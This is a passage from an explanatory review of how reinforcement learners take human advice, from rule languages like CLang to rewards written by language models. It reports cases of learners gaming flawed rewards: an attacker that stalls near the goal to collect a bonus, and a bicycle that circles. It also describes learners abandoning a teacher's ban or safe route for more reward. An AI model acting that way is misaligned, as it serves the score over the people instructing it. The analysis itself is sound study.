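The adviser would need another rule for enemies on the left and, in the older KBKR format, a Q-value. Advisers had less to specify in RATLE because its designers had already defined "near", but advisers still had to state directions and choose from the designers' terms. A programmer could find suitable numbers by experimenting, but most players could not supply them from memory, because they can land on an enemy without knowing the distance in blocks.

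### Rewards used as instructions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The robot used Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Players could use the mouse to send it a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. They were told that they could only give feedback, not tell the robot what to do. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task the robot could do alone afterwards. Some had experience with machine learning, and the average self-rating was 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. All but one succeeded in teaching the robot the task.

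Many players tried to give instructions anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it stood empty on the shelf. The robot had made no progress with the object that would merit a reward, so they probably meant "use this next". Eight players gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object the robot had just used.

Q-learning can't use such a hint as guidance, because it credits every reward to the last action. Suppose the robot has just put the eggs back on the shelf by mistake, and a player clicks on the bowl and sends 0.8. With the robot's learning rate of 0.3, the reward adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the value of putting the eggs back, so the hint reinforces the mistake.

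Players also praised more than they punished, with about 70% of their rewards positive. Most favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when the robot did little right. Some told the researchers they thought praise would teach it better. Others may have given up on punishment because the robot did not visibly react. Praise given at the wrong moment can teach a Q-learner to repeat a useless action.

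Players also timed their rewards poorly for Q-learning, which benefits most from early rewards. They gave more as training went on, apparently because they could see that their feedback was working. They were quick to notice what did not work, and many stopped clicking on objects after a while because the algorithm ignored which object they had clicked.

Thomaz and colleagues planned a version with a separate mouse button for guidance, and in later experiments with the game, guidance improved learning. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) directly compared the two ways of teaching. People who told the learner what to do were more accurate than people who judged what it had done, gave more advice per episode, and were willing to help for longer. Advice therefore seems to suit people better than scoring does. But these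 people were interacting with a learner, which is easier than writing general rules in advance.

### Five people explain a game

Krening and colleagues came closer to general advice by asking five people how to play Mario. After playing a few levels, each participant explained the game aloud as if to someone who knew nothing about it. The researcher then asked them to name one action for each object they could remember. Finally, the participants filled in a survey that gave them pictures of the objects and a list of actions.

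All five talked about objects, and none gave a number for any distance, position or speed. They also described what enemies look like, gave reasons for jumping, and recommended sequences such as speeding up before a leap. Several explained how to reach secret levels through tunnels, which this version of the game did not have. Nobody mentioned chasms in the free explanations, although chasms killed Mario more often than anything else.

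Advice got worse when the format was stricter, although there was more of it. The number of usable sentences rose from 19 in the free explanations to 27 when participants had to name an action for each object. However, nearly all of the 27 recommended jumping, and Mario eventually loses the level if he only jumps on the spot. Krening and colleagues attribute this to the effort of fitting an answer into a set form while remembering the game. The advice became more varied again in the survey, which removed most of that effort. The evidence is inconclusive because there were only five participants, and they all went through the formats in the same order. Still, CLang is far stricter than the format they had trouble with.

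### Sorting advice from warnings

To use free-form explanations, a program has to distinguish advice about what to do from warnings about what to avoid. Krening and colleagues did this with a sentiment classifier that Stanford researchers had trained on film reviews. They treated positive and neutral sentences as advice and negative ones as warnings.

The classifier often mistook advice for warnings because descriptions of games are full of unpleasant words. For example, it rated "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" as negative. The researchers therefore split each negative sentence into clauses and treated the sentence as advice if at least half of its clauses were not negative. "You should jump over" is neutral, so the example counted as advice. This raised accuracy from 56% to 83% for the free explanations and from 50% to 86% for the structured ones.

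The second result is less impressive than it looks, because only 4 of the 44 structured sentences were warnings, and a program that treated every sentence as advice would have been right 91% of the time. The classifier was more useful for the free explanations, where the reported error rates imply that roughly a third of the sentences were warnings. A mistake reverses the speaker's meaning, much as a lost "no" does in CLang. If the program takes "Do not walk right into an enemy" as advice, Mario will walk into enemies until he learns from experience not to.

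### Letting the learner find the conditions

Krening and colleagues dealt with the missing conditions by attaching advice to objects. The learner stores only the recommended action for each object. For each new position of the object relative to Mario, the learner follows the advice a fixed number of times, such as 25, while updating its Q-values as usual. It then relies on the Q-values alone.

One piece of advice was to jump quickly to the right on meeting a Goomba, a common enemy. The learner found by trial and error that this worked when the Goomba was to Mario's right at a medium distance, but injured Mario when the Goomba was directly overhead. The adviser had not specified these thresholds.

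This takes many trials. If a learner distinguished every square of a 22-by-22 grid around Mario, 25 attempts per square would add up to 12,100 for a single piece of advice. Experts who can write "within 2.5 blocks" save the learner most of those attempts.

To follow advice, the learner gives the recommended action a temporary value, such as 2,000, that is far above any possible reward. An action it is warned against gets −2,000. When several objects are in view, the learner adds up their values for each action. Suppose a person advises walking right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and warns against walking right into enemies. With a coin and an enemy in view, walking right scores 0 and jumping right scores 2,000, so Mario jumps. Opposing advice cancels out, as it did in the 2004 soccer learner, but only until the temporary values expire. After that, the learned values can reflect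 that an injury is much worse than a missed coin.

For the learning tests, the researchers used the survey answers, which already paired objects with actions. They did not measure how well Mario played with advice taken from free explanations, so the step from language to learning remained untested, as it had in the soccer work. They trained one agent on each participant's answers. After 400 trials, the agent with the best advice about chasms fell into about 16% of them, compared with 34% for an agent without advice. An agent with deliberately harmful advice also ended at 34%, so it had recovered but gained nothing. Mediocre advice could be harder to overcome than harmful advice because it earned some reward, so few other actions looked better and the learner was slow to find them.

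### Steering with four words

In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) asked even less of advisers, who steered the learner by saying "up", "down", "left" or "right". The name compares advice to a push. The learner obeys at once and keeps going in that direction for a set number of steps. It also remembers the advice for each place it passes through and follows it again on later visits, unless the person gives new advice there. Everywhere else, it chooses actions using a form of Q-learning.

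They compared this learner with policy shaping, in which a person praises or criticises what the learner has just done. Policy shaping treats each comment as evidence about whether the action was right, instead of adding it to the reward. Participants could word their comments freely, and a sentiment classifier sorted them into praise and criticism.

Twenty-four people aged 18 to 62 trained both learners, in random order. An earlier version of *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) reports that none was an expert in machine learning and that they included a piano teacher, a lawyer, a director of photography and a Marine veteran. They had to guide a figure through a small map to an injured person and then to the exit, while avoiding a radiation leak. They stopped when they were satisfied or had had enough, and rated each learner from 0 to 10.

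| Measure | Spoken directions compared with policy shaping | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | Lower | 0.005 |
| Clarity about how the learner used the input | Higher | 0.00001 |
| Performance, as rated by participants | Higher | 0.035 |
| Average reward | Higher | 0.0000003 |
| Training time | Shorter | 0.0008 |
| Number of instructions or comments | No significant difference | 0.26 |

The two learners differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered. One spoken direction could control several steps, while a comment concerned a single action. The four words also matched the game's four moves, so nothing had to be translated. Participants' own explanations suggest a further reason, since they were frustrated when they felt powerless, when they could not tell how the learner used their input, when the instructions were complicated, or when it did not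 respond immediately. They did not mention training time or reward, the usual measures in experiments with advice.

Simulated advisers can also be misleading. Krening and Feigh first tested their learner with a program that offered advice 20% of the time. In that test, making each direction last five steps instead of one eventually reduced the reward. This happened because the learner kept walking into walls and the program was slow to correct it, while a person watching would have done so immediately.

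Spoken directions are easy to give because they carry so little information. They apply to particular places on one map, and the learner can reuse them only because it returns to those places. In soccer, the exact same position rarely recurs, so a coach needs general rules.

### A ban that the reward does not support

Suppose a coach tells the players never to pass to the goalkeeper. If the coach thinks such passes usually go wrong, the learner can test that belief against the reward and should drop the rule if the belief is wrong. But the coach may instead want to protect a goalkeeper who is recovering from an injury. The reward counts only how long the team keeps the ball, so protecting her is a separate goal rather than a way to earn more reward.

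In CLang, both coaches would write the same rule, and Kuhlmann and colleagues' advice unit would subtract 2 from the value of passing to the goalkeeper. Suppose that pass is really worth 12 and the best alternative is worth 11. The advice lowers the pass's value to 10, so the player chooses the alternative. The player still passes to the goalkeeper occasionally when it explores, and each of these passes brings the estimate closer to 12. At keepaway's learning rate, the player starts choosing the pass after six exploratory passes. If it acts at random in 2.5% of its decisions and has three actions to choose from, six such passes take about 720 decisions on average.

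The learner has worked as its designers intended, because it cannot distinguish a mistaken tactic from a wish that the reward leaves out. The other methods would also lose the ban. In Pref-KBKR, the penalty for ignoring it fades on a fixed schedule. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and that policy includes passing to the goalkeeper whenever this keeps the ball longer.

Krening and Feigh argue for binding advice in cases like this. They distinguish training a learner faster from having it do the task the way a person wants. For the second aim, maximising reward can be a problem, because the learner may follow its teacher at first and later abandon the instructions, leaving the teacher feeling ignored. In their radiation game, two spoken directions take the learner along the shortest route, which runs beside the radiation, in 10 steps for a reward of 102. Four directions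 take it along a safer route in 12 steps for a reward of 100. A learner free to revise the advice would eventually switch to the shorter route for the two extra points.

The argument for revisable advice is that people are often wrong or vague. Kuhlmann and colleagues note that advice "need not be perfectly accurate, fully precise, nor completely specified". Nearly all the Mario players advised jumping, which would have been disastrous as a binding rule. Binding advice is less risky when the adviser watches and can correct the learner immediately, as in the radiation game. A general rule is riskier to make binding because it also applies to situations the adviser has never seen, where nobody may be watching.

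In *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*, Papudesi and Huber (2003) turned recommendations into extra reward, which they limited so that it could change how the learner did its task but not stop it from finishing. A bonus of r at every step forever is worth r/(1 − γ), so they kept the bonus for an action below (1 − γ) times the action's value, minus any task reward for it. With γ = 0.9, an action value of 10 and no task reward, the bonus has to stay below 1, so the learner cannot get more reward by going round in circles than by reaching the goal.

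They demonstrated this on a robot navigation task. Without advice, the robot took the shortest path. After the adviser recommended a certain move, the robot took a different route to the same target. The adviser then also recommended the reverse move, which could have trapped the robot in a loop but did not. In the coach's example, the same method would put a lasting penalty on passes to the goalkeeper. Since the method also limits penalties, the learner could still make such a pass if it was valuable enough.

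None of this helps unless the learner knows which kind of advice it has received. WAWA's advisers could mark how strong a suggestion was, but training could weaken even the strongest. Many of the Mario players offered something more useful without being asked: they gave reasons, for instance that Mario should jump on an enemy to avoid losing a life. Krening and colleagues suggest that a future learner could convert such reasons into rewards. A coach who mentions the goalkeeper's injury likewise supplies information the reward lacks, but a CLang rule can contain only a condition and a directive.

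## Why hand-built advice languages faded

Researchers built few new advice languages for reinforcement learners after about 2009. As a rough measure, Najar and Chetouani's 2020 survey lists ten works that used general advice, such as if-then rules, none later than 2010. It also lists 24 works in which people scored or criticised what the learner had done, 18 of them from 2009 or later.

Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin co-wrote six of the ten works on general advice, including the 2004 paper on CLang and keepaway. Three of the others learned to interpret English instructions and had no hand-built advice language, and the fourth is the card-playing system from 1981. An approach that depended heavily on one researcher's collaborations could fade just because that group took up other problems.

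The survey is incomplete. For example, its list of general advice omits the 2013 paper by Kunapuli and colleagues, which Shavlik also co-wrote. But that paper used advice for inverse reinforcement learning, not to help a learner earn a given reward.

### The electronic student

Some of the advice researchers moved on to Bootstrapped Learning, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Oblinger's (2006) slides on the programme's aims, *Bootstrapped Learning*, contrasted it with statistical learning, which builds models when people know only part of what matters. In Bootstrapped Learning, the instructor generally has all the relevant abilities and has to pass them on to an "electronic student". This left less room for the teacher to be wrong, a possibility that had been central to advice-taking.

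The research institute SRI led the first phase. According to Nextgov's *DARPA leads new AI research* (2007), its system was meant to learn from human instructors in any subject. One possible use was to let people who knew nothing about databases describe the information they needed. The hope was to combine speech, gestures and demonstration, but for research purposes the teacher and student exchanged symbolic messages in a formal language.

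*A Task Specification Language for Bootstrap Learning* (Fasel, Quinlan and Stone, 2009) presented a language for the reinforcement learning part of the programme. The language could describe a whole task, including the starting position, available actions, features, reward and the conditions that end a game. The paper's keepaway lesson took 29 lines. Advice needed only one command, which recommended an action under a given condition. How the recommendation was used depended on the learning algorithm.

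Their example of advice was to consider holding the ball if a taker is more than 50 metres away. The rule would never have applied, because the lesson's field measured 25 by 25 metres and two players on it could be at most about 35 metres apart. It was only an illustration, but it shows how easily even an expert can choose a useless threshold.

The advice in the experiment was a complete hand-written policy. A keeper received 10 extra points of reward for each action that agreed with this policy and lost 10 for each that didn't. It also copied the policy's choices at first, but less and less often over the first 30 games. The keepers soon held the ball for about 15 seconds, as long as the hand-written policy did, and eventually for up to 25 seconds, among the best results reported by then. Their neural network and its reuse of old experience probably contributed to these results. Fasel and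 colleagues left the translation from English to future work, as Kuhlmann and colleagues had done five years earlier.

Shavlik and Maclin joined the same programme. In 2010, Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, including both of them, described a system that translated a teacher's instruction into input for inductive logic programming. The student learned concepts from very few examples and some advice.

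### Formal advice after 2010

Formal advice did not disappear. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, in *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, revived it in 2017 with linear temporal logic, a language that engineers use to specify how a system should behave over time. The advice "get the key and then go to the door" becomes

◇(at(key) ∧ ○◇at(door))

where ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and ○ means "from the next step". Another symbol, □, means "always", so an adviser can also tell the learner always to avoid nails. RATLE's advisers had to name the actions to take. Here the adviser states what to achieve and in what order, and the learner has to find suitable actions.

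The system converts each formula into small automata that track how much of the advice the learner has carried out. The learner builds a model of what each action does in each state, and normally explores by heading for the nearest action it hasn't tried. With advice, it prefers untried actions that seem to bring it closer to the next part of the advice, and avoids those that seem to violate the advice. It still eventually tries every reachable action, so bad advice can delay it but cannot prevent it from finding the best policy, or a nearly best one if actions have unpredictable results.

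Toro Icarte and colleagues tested advice on ten random maps, each with four rooms connected by locked doors. Falling into a hole ended the game. Without advice, the learner never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Advice to collect keys and go to doors didn't help either, because the learner always fell into a hole first. It did best when it was also advised to avoid holes and nails. In a simpler room, advice about the key and the door quickly led to a reasonable policy, but the learner without advice found the best policy sooner.

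The designers still had to define the vocabulary. They needed only one predicate, "at", but the learner also needed a function that estimated the number of steps to each object. On a grid, they could use the distance and ignore walls. A concept such as "surrounded" would have required more work.

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2023) extended this idea with *RLang*, a formal language for giving a learner partial knowledge about any element of a task. A person can use it to describe rewards and the effects of actions, as well as a useful policy.

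### The price of a vocabulary

Hand-built advice languages may have faded partly because designers had to build a new vocabulary for every task. Fasel and colleagues' student needed seven actions and nine other functions, such as ones that measured angles or detected that the ball was out of play, before the keepaway lesson could begin. In 2020, Najar and Chetouani argued that people who write general rules need to understand the task, the environment and the robot's sensors and effectors.

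In the 2000s, much of this work was necessary anyway. The designers of keepaway had to define 13 features for the learner itself, and advisers could use many of the same distances and angles. Fasel and colleagues observed that experts usually re-coded the environment for each new experiment, with or without advice. They estimated that setting up their framework took about as much effort as an ordinary experiment on a single task.

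With deep reinforcement learning, defining a vocabulary for advice became extra work. From 2013, DeepMind's learners played Atari games using only the pixels on the screen. Such a learner has no input called "distance to goal" that a KBANN unit or a Pref-KBKR constraint could refer to, so someone would have to define that term just for the advice.

But the decline had begun several years earlier, so pixels cannot have started it. Pixels didn't make formal advice impossible either. Kuhlmann and colleagues' advice unit checked its rules against the full state of the game and didn't need the learner's features. The same unit could add its bonus to the Q-values of a network whose only input is pixels, as long as a simulator supplied the players' positions. A robot with a camera would first have to estimate those positions. Pixels therefore better explain why hand-built languages didn't come back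 than why they declined.

### Easier ways to teach

As hand-built advice languages were fading, Knox and Stone explained in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) why they preferred to have people score a learner's behaviour. They wrote that many advice-taking systems were inaccessible to non-technical users because they required advice in a scripting or programming language. The English component of the 2004 soccer project needed hand-labelled sentences, and researchers still had to work out how best to build advice into a learner. Knox and Stone added that a trainer may know that the learner has done badly without knowing why, and can then give a score much more easily than advice.

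Their alternative, TAMER, learns to predict the trainer's scores and takes the action with the highest predicted score. It needs no reward from the environment, and it doesn't add up future scores, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects.

In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) compared TAMER's results in the video game Tetris with published results for other learning methods:

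| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed for the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned to play passably within minutes but never came close to the best programs. Its appeal was that almost anyone could train it, since, as Knox and colleagues noted, everyone can criticize.

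Both papers presented a rival method, so their criticism of advice was not neutral. But Stone had co-written the 2004 paper on advice and knew the difficulties firsthand, and both papers called the informational richness of advice "clearly powerful". Stone and Fasel were working in the same year on the Bootstrapped Learning language, which had an advice command. They don't seem to have concluded that advice had failed.

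Pairwise comparisons, in which a person watches two clips of a learner's behaviour and picks the better one, probably became important too late to cause the decline. The examples Najar and Chetouani cite date from 2017 and 2018. By then, comparisons were a convenient way to train deep learners without naming anything in the game.

They convey much less than a rule does. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues object that each comparison supplies only one bit of information. A BreakAway rule can supply far more. Suppose an adviser chooses two of the 13 features, one of 25 thresholds for each, whether each value should be above or below its threshold, and which of the six actions to prefer to which other. This gives

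78 × 50 × 50 × 30 = 5,850,000

possible rules, so choosing one conveys about 22 bits, as much as 22 comparisons at best. But the adviser has to make all of those choices correctly, whereas someone who compares clips only has to recognise better play. People found it hard to state conditions and thresholds, and this was a strong reason to accept less informative feedback.

### The cost of labelled sentences

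A good semantic parser could have let advisers write in ordinary language instead of formal notation, but training one required a large collection of labelled sentences. Mooney (2008) called building such collections "an expensive, arduous task" in *Learning to Connect Language and Perception*. To keep the work manageable, his group had restricted its parsers to narrow applications such as database questions and RoboCup coaching.

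The group then turned to examples that were easier to collect. It asked people to commentate on simulated soccer games and recorded their comments together with the events on the field. Several events might occur around the time of a comment, and the recordings didn't show which one the speaker meant. The program first trained a parser as if every one of these events were correct. It then kept the most likely event for each comment and retrained the parser, and repeated this several times.

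The researchers had commentary on four games and tested the program on each one after training it on the other three. Judges rated the program's commentary only 0.7 points below human commentary on a five-point scale. But the program had learned to describe soccer games, not to take advice about them. *Learning Language from Ambiguous Perceptual Context* (Chen, 2012), a thesis that Mooney supervised, again cited the expense and expertise required for annotation as a reason to learn language without direct supervision.

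The need for labelled sentences helps explain why the soccer project never reached its aim of taking advice in English. Formal advice languages didn't need a parser, so people must have stopped using them for another reason. Without a parser, these languages were of little use to anyone except researchers, who could often improve a learner by changing its features or reward instead.

Disappointing results may also have contributed. Advice didn't speed up learning in the 2004 keepaway experiments, and the benefits of transferred rules in BreakAway were temporary. But Knox and colleagues didn't mention weak results among their objections to advice, and TAMER's final performance was also poor. Toro Icarte and colleagues' results on random maps show that advice can make a large difference when rewards are rare.

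Hand-built advice languages most likely faded because hardly anyone outside the small group of researchers who built them could use them, and those researchers moved on to methods that required less of the teacher. Deep learning later removed the hand-built features that had made the languages fairly easy to create.

### Learning to interpret advice

Other researchers began to replace the hand-built translator with a learned one. Najar and Chetouani describe a 2009 system by Branavan and colleagues that learned to follow written instructions for a computer program, such as "click start, point to search". It used reinforcement learning to work out what they meant, so it didn't need a labelled translation for each sentence.

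In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017) trained a neural network to translate descriptions of play in the arcade game Frogger into states and actions. In a new situation, the system looks for the training sentence that best fits the surroundings and one of the possible actions. It uses that sentence to estimate how suitable each action is, and combines the estimates with the learner's Q-values. The language counts for less as training goes on, so experience can override bad advice.

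The system learned faster than ordinary Q-learning on three new maps. It also did better than a learner that had received the same examples of states and actions without the sentences. On one map, where actions sometimes failed and half the spaces were likely to contain obstacles, only the learners with language settled on a good policy within 25,000 games. The system also tolerated errors in the sentences, and still did well when 40% of them came from a randomly chosen grammar rule.

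However, a program generated all the sentences from a grammar based on human speech. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that real language would vary more. The comparison also does not isolate the value of language, because the neural network may have generalised better than the simpler learner for other reasons. Training a similar network on the states and actions alone would have been a stronger test.

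Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, used 1,935 explanations that people had written about their moves in Frogger. Their learner took only pixels as input. One network learned to write advice for each image, much as an image-captioning program would, and another used the image and the advice to score the possible actions. The system blended these scores with the choices of an ordinary deep learner and gradually reduced their weight to zero over about 6,000 games.

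When the game gave frequent rewards, the advised learner improved much sooner, but the unadvised one eventually caught up. In a harder version, the only rewards were +400 for reaching the goal and −20 for dying. The unadvised learner learned to do nothing, because any move risked a penalty. The advised learner reached the goal and kept reaching it after the advice stopped. Designers could therefore guide a deep learner with language without named features. But Tasrin and colleagues didn't test a learner that was given the players' moves without their explanations, so the moves may have provided most of the help.

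Watkins and colleagues divided the problem into two stages. Their agent first learns to follow simple advice, such as a direction to move in, by earning rewards for obeying it. It can then use this skill to learn more abstract advice, such as a point to head for. In the second stage, a coach guides the agent through a new task, and the system trains a separate policy to reproduce the successful behaviour without advice. The table shows how often this final policy solved new mazes, compared with policies trained on demonstrations or on reward alone, at the same point in training:

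| Maze size | Advice about points to head for | Demonstrations | Reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 99% | 87% | 27% |
| 7 × 10 | 90% | 73% | 9% |
| 10 × 10 | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| 13 × 13 | 45% | 28% | 8% |

Even when Watkins and colleagues included the first stage, advice needed about an eighth as many human inputs as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as reward. They counted each piece of advice, demonstrated action or reward as one input, although some take much more effort than others. In a harder task with a four-legged robot, the agent failed completely in the largest maze. In the smaller mazes, learning from reward eventually gave nearly perfect results, while their method stopped improving earlier.

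The coaches in the main experiments were programs, and those in a small follow-up were researchers at Berkeley. The coaches also gave advice for particular moments, so the agent still didn't have to apply a general rule to situations the coach had never seen.

### Rewards written by language models

Large language models made it possible to translate English into program code without training a special parser. In 2023, researchers began to use them to write reward functions. The designer gives the model a description of the task and either a list of the variables it can use or the simulator's source code. The model writes a function that computes a reward from those variables, and a learner trains on that reward. The designer can return the results to the model and ask for a better version.

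*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to set the terms of a reward function for simulated robots. A planning program then found suitable movements quickly enough for a user to watch and correct them. The system handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the model chose from ready-made skills. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) trained reinforcement learners on rewards written by a language model. In 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, these rewards worked at least as well as those written by experts.

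*Eureka*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), added a search in which the language model wrote 16 reward functions at a time, the system trained a learner on each, and the model used the results to write the next 16. The final rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks. But each search trained learners on up to 80 rewards over five rounds. This is the same hidden tuning that Brys and Taylor described for hand-written bonuses, although a computer now does most of it.

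A language model removes much of the work of translating advice into a formal language. The adviser doesn't have to learn CLang, and nobody needs to label hundreds of sentences about soccer. If someone says "shoot when you're close and have an opening", the model can map this to the distance to the goal and the angle past the goalkeeper. It can also suggest values, such as 15 metres and 25 degrees, which most people would struggle to supply.

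The code still has a limited vocabulary, however, because it can only refer to information that the program can obtain. In a simulator, this includes the exact position of every player, but a robot needs other software to estimate positions from its cameras.

### Mistakes that translation does not remove

Even accurately translated advice can be wrong. Suppose an adviser tells a BreakAway attacker to stay close to the goal and score, and a language model adds a reward of 0.1 to the usual rewards for every step within 15 metres of the goal. A ten-second game has 100 steps. An attacker that keeps the ball near the goal for 60 steps and lets time run out earns 6 from the added reward and loses 1 for running out of time, for a total of 5. An attacker that gets there and scores immediately earns little more than 2. The learner will avoid shooting for as long as it can, much as the simulated bicycle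 rode in circles to collect its bonus.

A designer could instead ask the model to write a potential, so that the extra reward cancels and the best policy stays the same. This works only if the task already has a reward that measures success. When the model writes the entire reward from an English description, the learner will treat any mistake in the description as part of the goal. Eureka partly avoided this by choosing among rewards using a separate measure of success, which someone still had to define.

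Conflicting advice also remains a problem. In Kunapuli and colleagues' method, if an expert listed the same two states as both preferable and avoidable, the program would have no reason to value one above the other. A language model can flag such a contradiction for clarification. But "keep the ball safe" and "attack quickly" conflict only in some situations. The model has to assign points to each, just as Kuhlmann and colleagues had to choose a bonus of 2.0 for their rules. A search can adjust these numbers only if there is a reliable way to measure which compromise is better.

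In English, advisers can give the reasons that CLang left out. If a coach bans passes to the goalkeeper because she is injured, a language model could write a lasting penalty. If the coach says that such passes usually lose the ball, the model could treat the ban as a hint and let experience overturn it. Without a reason, the model has to guess which the coach means.
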